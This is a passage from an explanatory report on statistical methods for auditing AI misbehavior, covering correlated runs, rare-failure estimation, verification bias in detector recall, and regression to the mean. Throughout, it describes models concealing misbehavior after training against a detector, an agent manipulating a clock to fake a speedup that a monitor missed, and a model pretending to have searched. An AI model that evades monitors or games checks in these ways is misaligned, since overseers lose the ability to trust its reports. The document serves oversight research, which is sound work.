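For 100 scenarios with 20 runs each and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 2,000 episodes are worth about 300 independent ones (2,000/6.7). More runs would help very little, because even unlimited runs of these 100 scenarios would be worth only about 333 independent episodes (100/0.3). An auditor who wrote 2,000 scenarios and ran each once would have 2,000 independent episodes.

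If none of the 2,000 episodes is an incident, the auditor might set *n* to the effective sample size of 300 in the rule of three, which raises the upper bound from 0.15% to 1%. Kaur advises against using an effective sample size in an exact interval and recommends modeling the correlation directly. One such model, the beta-binomial, gives each scenario its own misbehavior rate. Its upper bound here is about 0.5%, so the substitution overstates the bound, though treating the episodes as independent still understates it by a factor of more than three. If all runs of a scenario gave the same result, the auditor would have only 100 independent observations, and the bound would be 3%.

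A correlation of 0.3 may be too low. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. The within-problem correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.744. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Intervals that treated every run as independent were about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems. For predicting performance on the same 99 problems, they were about twice as wide as necessary, because the difficulty of each problem was fixed. An auditor normally wants to draw conclusions about scenarios outside the test, and so needs the wider interval used for new problems.

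Zhou and colleagues measured programming success with a setting that makes outputs less varied than usual, so the correlation for rare misbehavior could be different. Some evidence on safety behavior comes from Larsen, cited in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), who found that changing the random seed and the amount of randomness in the output altered a model's safety decision on only about a quarter of prompts. Repeated runs are nearly identical in the extreme case of *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models that collected 6,750 runs from 225 short scenarios with randomness turned off. Counting those runs as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

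Published reports don't always give enough information to correct for this. Kaur discusses the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 harmful prompts produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. The interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 responses, and did not say how many of those were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

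Similarly, a human expert who sends a model a hundred messages, each building on the last, has made one attempt, not a hundred. Kaur says the evaluator has to start again with a different tester or random seed to get a second independent observation.

### Claims about a training method

Testing whether one particular model misbehaves takes more episodes from that model. Testing whether a training method removes misbehavior also takes more models, because the same method can give different results each time. Each training run then counts as one independent observation. Even if a million episodes established that one trained model had hidden nothing, the method could still lead to concealment in up to 95% of runs. Ten clean runs out of ten would lower this upper bound to 26%.

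*The MultiBERTs* (2021) draws this distinction between a trained model and the procedure that produced it. The researchers released 25 versions of BERT, an early language model, that differed only in their starting weights and the order of the training data, so that others could check whether a finding held for more than one version. Safety test results also vary between such versions. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers trained sets of five models that differed only in the random seed. Further training made the models more harmful in every case, but by different amounts.

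Researchers rarely repeat training many times, because it costs much more than running extra episodes. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) gives this reason for drawing most of its results from a single model. The resulting error can be large. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one training recipe with different seeds and found that the variation between runs was about twice the error usually quoted for the test.

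Wong and colleagues ran each experiment ten times, but even ten runs give only a rough estimate of how often the method fails. Where four of the ten runs ended in cheating, the 95% interval for the failure rate is 12% to 74%.

### Estimating a rate too low to count

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) show in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* how much work direct counting can take. They asked Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to complete a line of code that compares two secret tokens. The secure solution takes the same time whatever the tokens contain. An ordinary equality test counts as a failure because its running time can reveal information about the secret. They then trained the model further to prefer the secure solution.

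With 2,000 episodes each from the original and trained models, the researchers typically saw no failures. The rule of three gave a 95% upper bound of 0.15% on both failure rates, but the researchers could not tell whether training had made the failure rarer. They needed a few hundred thousand episodes in total before the two confidence intervals no longer overlapped and they could conclude that it had.

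Their alternative is to make the failure common, measure it, and calculate back to the rate in the real models. It has three steps.

The first step, *amplify*, exaggerates the difference between the original and the trained model. Both assign a probability to every possible next token. The researchers combine them into a new distribution:

log *p*(α) = log *p*(original) + α × [log *p*(original) − log *p*(trained)] − constant

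The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the trained model, and setting it to 0 gives the original. Larger values move further from the trained model. Suppose a token that leads to failure has a probability of 0.1% in the original model and 0.01% in the trained one. Each increase of 1 in α multiplies the token's weight by ten, so before rescaling the weight is about 1% at α = 1 and about 10% at α = 2.

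The second step, *locate*, chooses a value of α. Failures must be frequent enough to measure, but if nearly every answer fails, the failure rate levels off and no longer indicates what the rate would be at lower values of α. The researchers generate 128 unlabeled answers at each of several values of α, calculate how far the distribution has moved from the original model, and use this to derive a rough curve for the failure rate. They then choose the highest α in the stretch where the logarithm of the rate rises in a nearly straight line. For the token comparison, this was 4.5.

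In the third step, *estimate*, they generate 1,024 new answers at that value and label them. In the example, 124 answers, or 12%, were failures. To calculate back, they also need the slope of the line. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers, so its slope can be estimated from the failures in the sample. For each one, the researchers use the token probabilities to calculate how quickly the logarithm of its probability changes with α. The average is the slope *s* of the logarithm of the failure rate, and the estimated rate at any other α is:

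estimated rate = 12% × e^(*s* × (α − 4.5))

With an illustrative slope of 1.5, going from 4.5 down to −1 divides the rate by about 3,800, which gives 0.003% for the trained model. A small error in the slope has a large effect over that distance. A slope of 1.65 would cut the estimate by more than half.

Reichherzer and colleagues tested the method on 41 failure rates that they had also measured by direct counting. Twenty-nine came from single lines of code and 12 from complete functions. The lowest rates were a few in 100,000. The estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 of the 41. For complete functions, the two largest misses were one estimate that was about one eighth of the count and another that was five times the count.

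The researchers also used importance sampling to calculate a second estimate from the same answers. This method weights each failure by how probable it is in the model of interest relative to the amplified one. It does not assume a straight line, but it works only if the amplified model produces the same kinds of failure as the model of interest. On one function the amplified model did not, and the second estimate was about 77 times too low.

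Accuracy to within a factor of three is enough to distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000, but not to confirm that training halved a rate. The method also can't establish whether training reduced failures at all, because any pair of estimates it gives will show an improvement. The original and trained models are one unit of α apart, so the ratio of their estimated rates is always e^*s*, and the method gives no estimate when the slope *s* is zero or negative. Evidence that training reduced failures has to come from elsewhere, such as direct counts or the importance-sampling estimate.

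Training against a detector could make the method misleading in another way, because it may make flagged misbehavior rarer and unflagged misbehavior more common. Reversing that training would then bring back the flagged kind and suppress the unflagged kind, which the auditor most needs to find. Reichherzer and colleagues did not test this case, since they trained their models on secure examples and not against a detector. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the model under study, without reversing its training, and devote more of the budget to unfinished answers that seem likely to end in failure. But they pick those answers using the model's internal representations, which Wong and colleagues found can change when a model is trained against a probe.

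The method also needs a labeler that the auditor can trust to apply one fixed definition of failure. Reichherzer and colleagues labeled single lines of code with a program that recognizes the insecure form, and complete functions with a benchmark's tests. If the labeler misses some form of misbehavior, that form will stay uncounted even after amplification.

False positives are just as serious at such low rates. One benchmark task asked for a function that reads a file without executing malicious content hidden in it. For two trained versions of the model, the researchers counted 5 failures in 50,000 episodes and 8 in 100,000. In all 13, the model had used the safe way of reading the file but had not handled the resulting error correctly. These answers failed the test, although they did not show the security flaw it was meant to detect.

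## What can be learned from flagged outputs alone?

Labeling random episodes is a slow way to find misbehavior because very few contain any. Reading flagged episodes turns up far more. In the running example, 320 of the 330 episodes flagged before training were incidents, whereas 330 random episodes would have contained about 13. But flagged episodes don't include the misbehavior the detector missed, so reading them can't show how much it missed.

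### Precision without recall

Even if reviewers judge all 40 episodes flagged after training correctly, they can't tell whether training removed the misbehavior or concealed it, because in both cases 30 of the flags are incidents and 10 are innocent episodes, a precision of 75%.

The review establishes how many incidents the detector caught, but not how many occurred or what share of them it caught. If the auditor knows nothing about the other 9,960 episodes, there could be anywhere from 30 incidents (100% recall) to 9,990 (0.3% recall).

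Precision fell from 97% before training to 75% after it. This drop does not show that the detector got worse, because precision falls whenever the detector catches fewer incidents and raises as many false flags as before, which happens in both worlds. High precision would not be reassuring either, because a detector that recognizes only one blatant form of cheating can be right every time it raises a flag and still miss most of the cheating.

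The 30 confirmed incidents are enough to refute a claim that the misbehavior has disappeared, and they show which kinds the detector still catches. When misbehavior is rare, the 10 false flags also give a good estimate of the false-positive rate. It is about 0.1% whether there are 9,600 innocent episodes (under concealment) or 9,962 (under removal).

### Verification bias in medicine

Medical researchers have the same problem when mostly patients who test positive go on to have the definitive test. They call the resulting error *verification bias*. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) explain in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* that such studies overestimate sensitivity, because they find few of the false negatives, and underestimate specificity, because they find few of the true negatives.

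Prostate cancer screening is a typical example. A blood test measures prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that the prostate produces and tumors overproduce. Doctors usually recommend a biopsy only if the PSA level is above a threshold, such as 4 nanograms per milliliter. If nobody below the threshold has a biopsy, every cancer that doctors find is in a man who tested positive, and the test appears to have 100% sensitivity.

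Rinaa Punglia and her colleagues corrected for this bias in a study of 6,691 men (PBS, 2003). They estimated that the test missed 82% of tumors in men under 60 and 65% in older men. They said doctors had overestimated the test's accuracy because they did not routinely check men with apparently healthy readings.

The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial was a more direct check because, after seven years, its investigators recommended a biopsy to every participant without a cancer diagnosis, whatever his PSA level. Ankerst, Chi and colleagues (2005) found in *Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level* that a threshold of 4.1 had a sensitivity of 20.5% and a specificity of 93.8%. A threshold of 1.1 raised sensitivity to 83.4% but reduced specificity to 38.9%. Only 65% of the men in the analysis had a biopsy. The trial had also admitted only men with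 a PSA level of 3.0 or less, which probably made positive tests rarer than among men in general.

### The Begg–Greenes correction

In 1983, Begg and Greenes published a correction for studies that verify at least some patients with negative results. It takes the share of sick patients among those verified in each group and applies it to the whole group. For an audit, the formula is:

corrected recall = *F* / (*F* + *U*)

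*F* = all flagged episodes × share of the reviewed flagged episodes that are incidents

*U* = all unflagged episodes × share of the reviewed unflagged episodes that are incidents

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate verification bias with an imaginary cancer scan of 500 patients. The scan is abnormal in 100 patients, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 are found to have cancer. It is normal in the other 400, of whom 40 have a biopsy and 5 are found to have cancer. Among patients who have a biopsy, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. The correction gives an estimated 100 × 50/75 ≈ 67 cancers among all patients with an abnormal scan and 400 × 5/40 = 50 among all those with a normal one, so the corrected sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%.

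The effect can be as large in real data. Pavlou and colleagues cite a study of a heart scan for coronary artery disease in which the correction reduced the estimated sensitivity from 98% to 65%. Precision usually changes little, because it depends only on patients who tested positive, and most of them have the definitive test.

The correction assumes that the choice of whom to verify depends only on recorded results. This means that among patients with the same recorded results, those who have the disease must be no more likely to have the definitive test than those who don't (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022, *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*).

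An audit can easily break this assumption. Suppose training has removed the misbehavior, leaving 8 misses among the 9,960 unflagged episodes. The auditor reads only the 50 unflagged episodes that users complained about, and 4 of them are misses. The formula then gives about 800 misses and a recall of about 4%, so removal looks like severe concealment. If the developer has a record of every complaint, the auditor can treat those 50 episodes as a separate group and read a random sample of the rest. Reviewers who skip long transcripts will instead underestimate the misses if the model misbehaves mostly in long sessions.

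In Day and colleagues' data, the estimated sensitivity of MRI depends heavily on one patient. Their study gave 403 men three screening tests for prostate cancer and recommended a biopsy to anyone who tested positive on at least one. Only one man who was negative on all three had a biopsy, because a computer system had found a suspicious area in his MRI scan. The correction uses his result to represent 220 other men with three negative results. He evidently had no cancer, because the correction raised the number of cancers only from 16 to 18. If his biopsy had found cancer, the correction would have added another 220 cancers, and the estimated sensitivity of MRI would have dropped from 88% to about 7%. Day and colleagues recommend verifying a random selection of people with negative results.

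### Corrections based on a few false negatives

Even when the assumption holds, the correction is unreliable if reviewers find only a few false negatives. In Cronin and Vickers's example of 500 patients, each cancer found after a normal scan counts as ten. Five such cancers give a corrected sensitivity of 57%. Two would give 77%, one would give 87%, and none would give 100%.

Cronin and Vickers tested the problem by simulating a screening study of 5,000 people, 10% of whom had the disease. About 10% of participants had the definitive test, and people with higher screening results were more likely to have it. Because selection for the definitive test depended only on the screening result, the correction's assumption held exactly. They then estimated the probability that the screening test ranked a sick person above a healthy one, which had a true value of 0.75.

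They repeated the selection five times on the same 5,000 people and found between zero and four false negatives each time, here meaning sick people whose screening result was below the median. The corrected estimates ranged from 0.55 to 0.85. Over 2,000 new simulations, the average estimate was 0.758, close to the truth, but the middle 95% of the estimates ran from 0.577 to 0.860. If everyone had taken the definitive test, that range would have been 0.728 to 0.774.

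Confidence intervals did not reliably show how far off the estimates could be. Cronin and Vickers calculated 95% intervals by bootstrapping, and these intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time. Bootstrapping repeatedly draws new samples from the data, so if the data contain no false negatives, the new samples won't either.

The number of false negatives mattered more than the number of people verified. In one version of the simulation, 60% of participants had the definitive test, but almost none of them had low screening results, and the estimates ranged from 0.552 to 0.819. In another, only 10% had the test, but they were spread more evenly across high and low results. The estimates then ranged only from 0.677 to 0.820, and the intervals contained the true value 93% of the time. An auditor should therefore read unflagged episodes with a range of scores, not only those just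 below the detector's threshold.

Cronin and Vickers found the same fragility in published research. A study of a test for human papillomavirus, a cause of cervical cancer, found no false negatives and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. A single false negative would have reduced that figure to 70%. The heart-scan study found 32 false negatives, and its estimate was much more stable. It reported a corrected sensitivity of 65%, which would have been 68% with 25 false negatives or 62% with 40.

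### Reading a random sample of unflagged episodes

Random selection is easier in an AI audit than in medicine, where it would mean biopsies for people with no sign of disease. Reading a transcript takes time but doesn't harm anyone.

Suppose the auditor in the running example reads all 40 flagged episodes and a random 500 of the 9,960 unflagged ones. The expected number of misses in the sample is 500 × 8/9,960, or 0.4, in the removal case and 500 × 370/9,960, or about 19, in the concealment case. If there were 370 misses, the chance of finding at most one would be less than one in a million.

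The auditor has to weight the results before calculating recall, because the review includes all the flagged incidents but only a sample of 500 of the 9,960 unflagged episodes. Under concealment, the review would find 30 flagged incidents and about 19 misses. Each miss represents about 20 among the unflagged episodes (9,960/500), so the 19 misses represent about 378, and recall is 30/408, or about 7%. Without weighting, the calculation would be 30/49, giving a recall of 61%.

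The table shows what the auditor could conclude from different results. The interval for zero misses uses the rule of three, and the others are exact 95% intervals.

| Misses found among 500 unflagged episodes | Estimated misses among all 9,960 | Estimated recall | Interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 33% to 100% |
| 1 | 20 | 60% | 21% to 98% |
| 2 | 40 | 43% | 17% to 86% |
| 6 | 120 | 20% | 10% to 41% |
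| 19 | 378 | 7% | 5% to 12% |

Six misses are expected in the mixed case described earlier, where 150 incidents remain after training and recall is 20%. The interval for recall is still wide, but it clearly excludes the 80% measured before training.

Under removal, the detector catches about 80% of incidents, but it could look perfect to one auditor and mediocre to another because the result depends heavily on luck. An auditor who checks 500 unflagged episodes has a 66% chance of finding no misses and a 28% chance of finding one. Finding one is compatible with a miss rate anywhere from 0.005% to 1.1% of unflagged episodes, or between about half a miss and 110 misses in total, so recall could be anywhere from 98% down to 21%. Finding none still allows about 60 misses, which would mean a recall of 33%.

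The sample is more informative about the true misbehavior rate. The 10,000 episodes include at most about 90 incidents (0.9%) if the auditor finds no misses in the sample, and at most about 140 (1.4%) if the auditor finds one. Both rates are well below the 4% from before training, so the auditor can still conclude that training removed most of the misbehavior.

Reviewing the flagged and unflagged episodes separately also saves work. Under concealment, these 540 episodes give an interval for recall of 5% to 12%, while the 2,000 episodes drawn at random from the whole set give a wider one, 3% to 16%. The random sample would contain only about 8 of the 40 flagged episodes.

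Showing that recall is still high takes much more reading. If the auditor read 2,000 unflagged episodes and found no misses, recall would be at least 67%. But if there were 8 misses, the auditor would have only a 17% chance of finding none in a sample that size. Reading all 9,960 unflagged episodes would reveal all 8 and show that the detector caught 30 of the 38 incidents in this set. The estimate of its recall on similar future episodes would still have an interval of about 63% to 90%.

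If a reviewer wrongly labels one innocent episode in the sample as an incident, the estimated number of misses rises by 20, so it is worth having a second person check each apparent miss.

### A judge that caught about one defect in five

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, measured how many defects an automated judge missed in a working product, an AI agent that takes food and drink orders, here for a coffee brand in Singapore. A program generated test conversations with five to nine customer messages each. A language model judged the conversations, and an automatic gate decided whether each one had passed. Human reviewers read the full conversations and the agent's calls to other software, whether or not the gate had raised an alarm, to find the defects it had let through.

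In one batch, the reviewers identified nine recurring kinds of defect, and the gate had caught two of them (22%, interval 6% to 55%). In another batch, of 100 conversations, they confirmed 23 defects, but the gate had passed every conversation. The researchers put the overall share at about 18%. They treat this as a rough figure because some batches were tallied by kind of defect and others by individual defect.

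Many of the missed defects spanned several messages, such as losing track of what was in the cart or failing to place an order after the customer had confirmed it. In a set of 220 conversations, the language model noted a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of these notes described a problem with the cart or with confirming the order. Its grading scheme had no category for such problems, so it marked 113 of the 114 as failures of "brand voice". The gate did not use the grades or notes. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The 18% therefore measures the recall of the whole system, not the language model's ability to recognize defects.

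Zhang and colleagues also explain that the Rogan–Gladen estimator can't correct a flag rate of zero, because it scales up the observed flags and there are none. If the gate never raises a false alarm, the estimate is zero at any recall above zero. If it sometimes raises one, and recall is higher than the false-positive rate, the estimate is negative. With a flag rate of 10%, a recall of 20% and no false positives, the estimated true rate would be 50%.

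If recall is known to be well above zero, a flag rate of zero still gives an upper bound on the true rate, 3/(*r* × *n*). Zhang and colleagues conclude that it can't limit the true rate without human labels, which is slightly too strong, though labels are normally needed to establish recall. In the batch of 100 conversations, human labels showed that the gate caught none of 23 defects, so its recall could have been zero, in which case there is no upper bound. Similarly, a developer whose detector stops flagging anything after training can't rule out zero recall until someone reads unflagged episodes.

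The exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. The test program favored scenarios with the kinds of defect the gate was worst at catching, so the gate's recall on ordinary orders would probably be higher. The reviewers also missed defects. When two people independently labeled the same 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with only 8 in common.

Human reviewers can miss misbehavior, just as medicine's definitive tests can miss disease. *Investigating the prostate specific antigen, body mass index and age relationship* cites a cadaver study in which a 12-sample biopsy detected only 36% to 53% of all prostate cancers, though it found about 80% of the clinically significant ones. If reviewers recognize only half of the detector's misses in a random sample, the true number is about twice the estimate.

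### Collections of known incidents

Developers also test detectors on collections of known incidents, which can suffer from verification bias even if people have carefully checked every item. Suppose that, under concealment, a team collects the 30 flagged incidents and finds 10 of the 370 misses by searching for suspicious words. The detector flagged 30 of these 40 incidents, so its recall appears to be 75%, close to the 80% from before training, but its real recall is 7.5%. If the team put 75% into the Rogan–Gladen formula, the detector's 40 flags would imply a misbehavior rate of about 0.4%, when the true rate is still 4%.

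MALT is a real dataset with this kind of bias. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, released it in 2025 for testing monitors, which are language models that look for misbehavior in transcripts. It contains 10,919 transcripts of AI agents working on software and research tasks. In 103 of them, the agent bypassed or ignored the task's rules without being told to. METR found these cases by investigating unusual scores, searching for words such as "hack" and "exploit", and having language models classify some of the transcripts. People then reviewed each case before METR included it.

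That review makes it unlikely that the 103 examples include innocent transcripts, but it can't add cheating transcripts that the search missed. METR was unlikely to find a transcript if the agent cheated without getting an unusual score, using any of the search words or being flagged by a classifier. METR warns that, because of such selection effects, the frequency of a label in MALT does not show how common the behavior is.

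Estimates of recall also depend on how the known cheating was found. METR's best monitor caught 87% of the cheating in MALT when its threshold was set to flag 5% of innocent transcripts. Its recall could be lower on cheating that METR's searches would miss. Training against a monitor could widen the gap if the model learned to avoid the signs that both the monitor and the searches rely on.

MALT also includes 8,229 transcripts that METR presumes to be innocent but has not manually reviewed. METR estimates that 6% of these labels are wrong, which would be about 490 transcripts, nearly five times the number of known cheating examples. These may not all be cheating, since MALT also labels other behavior, such as giving up on a task early. METR excluded the unreviewed transcripts when it evaluated the monitors.

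A search that doesn't depend on the monitor can reveal that the monitor misses some incidents. METR found a few obvious cases of cheating by other methods after its monitors had failed to flag them. In one transcript, an agent that was supposed to make a program run faster changed the clock instead, so that the measured time shrank by a factor of a thousand. The monitor gave the transcript 0 out of 10 for cheating, with the explanation that the agent had not manipulated any timers. Estimating how often the monitor misses cheating requires a random sample that includes transcripts no search picked out.

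## Why do the worst cases improve on a second test even without training?

To save time, an auditor might retest only the scenarios in which the model misbehaved before training. On average, the results would improve even if training had changed nothing. In some of those scenarios the model usually behaves well, and the auditor selected them only because of one unlucky run, which probably won't recur. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

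### From Galton's heights to a formula

Bland and Altman (1994), in *Statistic Notes*, trace the word "regression" to Francis Galton, who compared people's heights with the average height of their parents. Parents and children both averaged 68.2 inches, but tall parents had children who were on average shorter than they were, and short parents had children who were on average taller.

*Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding* gives a numerical example using the heights of parents and their children. It assumes a standard deviation of 2 inches for the parents' average height and 2.8 inches for the children's height, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. Parents who average 70.2 inches are one standard deviation above the mean of 68.2 inches. Their children's expected height is 68.2 + 0.5 × (2.8/2) × 2 = 69.6 inches, only half a standard deviation above the mean. The shift toward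 the mean disappears only if the correlation is perfect.

The same thing happens when researchers measure the same people twice. Barnett, van der Pols and Dobson (2005) explain in *Regression to the mean* that this effect can make natural variation look like real change. It is more noticeable when measurement error is large, and when researchers remeasure only people they chose because of their first results.

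Its size depends on the *reliability* of the measurement, which is the share of the variation in single results that comes from lasting differences and not from chance. For a group picked on its first result, the expected shift toward the mean is:

expected change = (1 − reliability) × distance of the first result from the overall mean

Cambridge Blog gives the example of a trial that admits only patients with a diastolic blood pressure of at least 95 mmHg. If the population average is 80 and a single reading has a reliability of 0.7, a patient who measures 100 at admission should measure about 94 the next time, a fall of 6 mmHg without any treatment.

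Experts have made this mistake too. In *The Triumph of Mediocrity in Business* (1933), Horace Secrist concluded that all companies were converging toward mediocrity. Harold Hotelling pointed out the error the same year, but Kelly and Price (2005) cite prominent economists who repeated it as late as 2000.

### A fall of 71 points without training

Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time in each of 900 low-risk test scenarios and 50% of the time in each of 100 high-risk ones. Running every scenario once should produce about 95 incidents, 45 from the low-risk scenarios and 50 from the high-risk ones.

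The auditor then reruns only those 95 scenarios on the same untrained model. The 45 low-risk scenarios should produce about 2 incidents and the 50 high-risk scenarios about 25. The misbehavior rate on the list drops from 100% to about 29%, or 27 out of 95.

The formula gives the same answer. The overall misbehavior rate is 9.5%, so the variance of a single result, counted as 1 for an incident and 0 otherwise, is 0.095 × 0.905 = 0.086. The variance of the scenarios' true rates is 0.9 × (0.05 − 0.095)² + 0.1 × (0.50 − 0.095)² = 0.018. Reliability is therefore 0.018/0.086, or 0.21, and the expected fall is (1 − 0.21) × (100 − 9.5), or about 71 percentage points.

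Meanwhile, a second run of the 905 scenarios that produced no incident the first time should produce about 68, which brings the total back to 95. An auditor who reruns only the failures sees the improvement but misses the new incidents that cancel it out.

Choosing scenarios based on more runs makes the effect much smaller. If the auditor runs every scenario ten times and keeps those with at least three incidents, the list will contain about 105 scenarios, with an average misbehavior rate of 50% in those runs. Running the same scenarios ten more times will give about 46%.

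### How the fall hides concealment

Now suppose that training only conceals the misbehavior. The trained model misbehaves as often as before in every scenario, but the detector's recall drops from 80% to 7.5%, as in the running example. To check the result, the auditor runs the trained model on the 95 scenarios and has people label every episode. The table shows the expected results for this run and for a second run of the untrained model.

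| Results on the 95 scenarios | Untrained model, first run | Untrained model, second run | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents found by hand | 95 | 27 | 27 |
| Incidents flagged | 76 | 22 | 2 |

Without the middle column, the auditor sees flags fall from 76 to 2 and hand-labeled incidents fall from 95 to 27. The labels are correct and do not depend on the detector, so training seems to have removed about 70% of the misbehavior. But the true rate on fresh scenarios is still 9.5%.

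The second run of the untrained model shows that training removed nothing. Without that run, an auditor who compared the labels with the flags would learn that the detector caught only 2 of the 27 incidents, but could still think the 27 were what remained of a problem that training had mostly solved.

### Variation between runs

How far results regress depends on how consistently a model behaves. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran two small models on 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark, five times per prompt in one round and 150 times in another. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 7.50% of responses were unsafe in the five-run round and 7.54% in the 150-run round. But 790 prompts that had produced no unsafe response in the five-run round produced at least one in the 150-run round.

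The other model, Gemma 3n E4B, gave an unsafe response to 84 prompts in the short round. Eight of those prompts led to no unsafe responses in the 150 runs of the longer round. If a developer had trained the model between the two rounds, all eight would have looked like successes. Some of these changes may be due to the automated judge, which agreed with a human reader on only 80% of 200 responses.

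*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) ran 876 harmful requests 20 times on each of four models, varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the output is. As mentioned earlier, the safety decision changed for about a quarter of the requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the majority decision 92.5% of the time.

The variation was concentrated in borderline requests. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 runs agreed. By that standard, 89% of the requests involving copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. A list of failures with many borderline requests will therefore tend to improve more on a second test.

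Part of the variation came from the judge that labeled the responses. At the lowest temperature, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses to each of 154 requests, and the judge still gave mixed labels for nine of those requests. An auditor who picks scenarios by a judge's verdict therefore picks some because of the judge's random errors, which may not recur when the judge grades a new run.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured reliability directly with the intraclass correlation, which is the within-cluster correlation used earlier for repeated runs. They ran AI agents repeatedly on GAIA, a benchmark whose questions can take many steps and several tools to answer, and found reliabilities from 0.304 to 0.774. The lowest was for GPT-4o on the hardest questions, where its accuracy was 6.6%. By the formula, if it answered one of those questions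 correctly once, it would do so again only about 35% of the time.

Given the example's overall failure rate of 9.5%, scenarios that failed once would fail again 37% of the time if misbehavior were as consistent as GPT-4o's answers to those questions. They would fail again 77% of the time if the reliability were 0.744, the median that Zhou and colleagues found for programming problems. But both reliabilities describe success at tasks, and rare misbehavior could be more or less consistent.

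*StudentEval* (2023), an earlier study, found individual failures that it calls "cases of bad luck". It collected prompts that students had written for code-writing models. Some prompts that had failed when a student tried them succeeded more than 80% of the time on repeated runs.

### Choosing the best checkpoint or detector

The same effect appears when a developer picks the best of many results. During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and later choose one to keep. If 20 checkpoints are equally bad, each with a flag rate of 2%, a test of 500 episodes should produce about 10 flags for each. Some will have fewer by luck, and the lowest count among the 20 will be about 5 on average. If the developer chooses the checkpoint with the lowest count, its flag rate will appear to be about 1%, though its true rate is still 2%.

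Any one checkpoint has about a 7% chance of getting 5 flags or fewer, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is about 74%. Another 500 episodes from the chosen checkpoint should produce about 10 flags.

On an expense reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on business software, Qwen scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, while Gemini scored 0.70 once and 0.10 twice. Reporting only the best runs would be misleading because neither agent reliably repeated its high score. Choosing the best of several checkpoints can mislead in the same way, although these scores came from repeated runs of the same agents.

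Choosing the checkpoint with the fewest flags can also mislead when the detector's recall really differs between checkpoints. If they all misbehave equally often, this choice favors the one whose misbehavior the detector misses most often. Fresh episodes would not expose this, because the detector would flag few of those too. Someone would have to label unflagged episodes to find the missed misbehavior.

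Choosing the best of several detectors can lead to the opposite mistake. Suppose a developer tests ten detectors, each with a true recall of 80%, on a validation set with 30 incidents. Each detector will catch 24 incidents on average, but the best of the ten will catch about 27 on average, an apparent recall of about 90%. On new incidents, its recall will be about 80% even without any training. A developer who measures it again only after training might conclude that the model had learned to evade the detector, when nothing had changed.

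Developers can avoid both errors by choosing on one set of episodes and measuring on another. Scientifically Sound's *More on regression to the mean* (2018) similarly recommends that researchers who study people take two baseline measurements, preferably on different occasions, and use one to select participants and the other in the analysis. The second set of episodes has to include incidents from the untrained model, so that the developer knows the detector's real recall before training.

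Wong and colleagues measured a fall in recall from 89% to 48% on the same set of incidents. Such a drop is harder to explain by luck, because even if luck had inflated the first figure, scoring the same answers again with an unchanged model would have given the same result.

### Rerunning the untrained model

In medicine, a control group shows how much patients would have improved without treatment. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that without a comparison group, regression to the mean can easily be mistaken for the effect of a health program. AI developers can make a closer comparison than most medical researchers because they can run the untrained model on the same scenarios as the trained one.

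In the example of 95 scenarios, the untrained model produced 27 incidents on its second run, which is the baseline for the trained model. If the trained model also produces about 27, there is no sign of improvement, but if it produces 5, training has made a real difference on these scenarios. A single rerun could easily give anything from 20 to 35 incidents by chance, so it is worth running each scenario several times on both models.

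OpenAI made this kind of comparison in the test on recorded coding sessions described earlier. GPT-5.5 and the older GPT-5.4 Thinking continued from the same points, so OpenAI could compare their new results with each other instead of comparing GPT-5.5's with the original outcomes.

Rerunning the old model also shows changes caused by the test itself. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last response and had a new model write another to estimate how often it would misbehave after release. One behavior was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something.

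In real use, GPT-5.2 did this 11.0 times per 100,000 responses. The test gave a rate of 1.7 for GPT-5.4, which looks like a fall of 85%, but GPT-5.4's actual rate after release was 35.2. To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 redo its own conversations from real use. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the test environment and the real one. A developer could have made a fairer comparison by running GPT-5.2 through the same test.

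Researchers can also try to correct for regression to the mean by calculation, but *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (2025) warns that this can do more harm than good. Even latent change score modeling, which psychologists use to study change, is vulnerable to regression to the mean when there is only one measurement before and one after. Running the untrained model again makes this correction unnecessary.

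### Tests built from earlier failures

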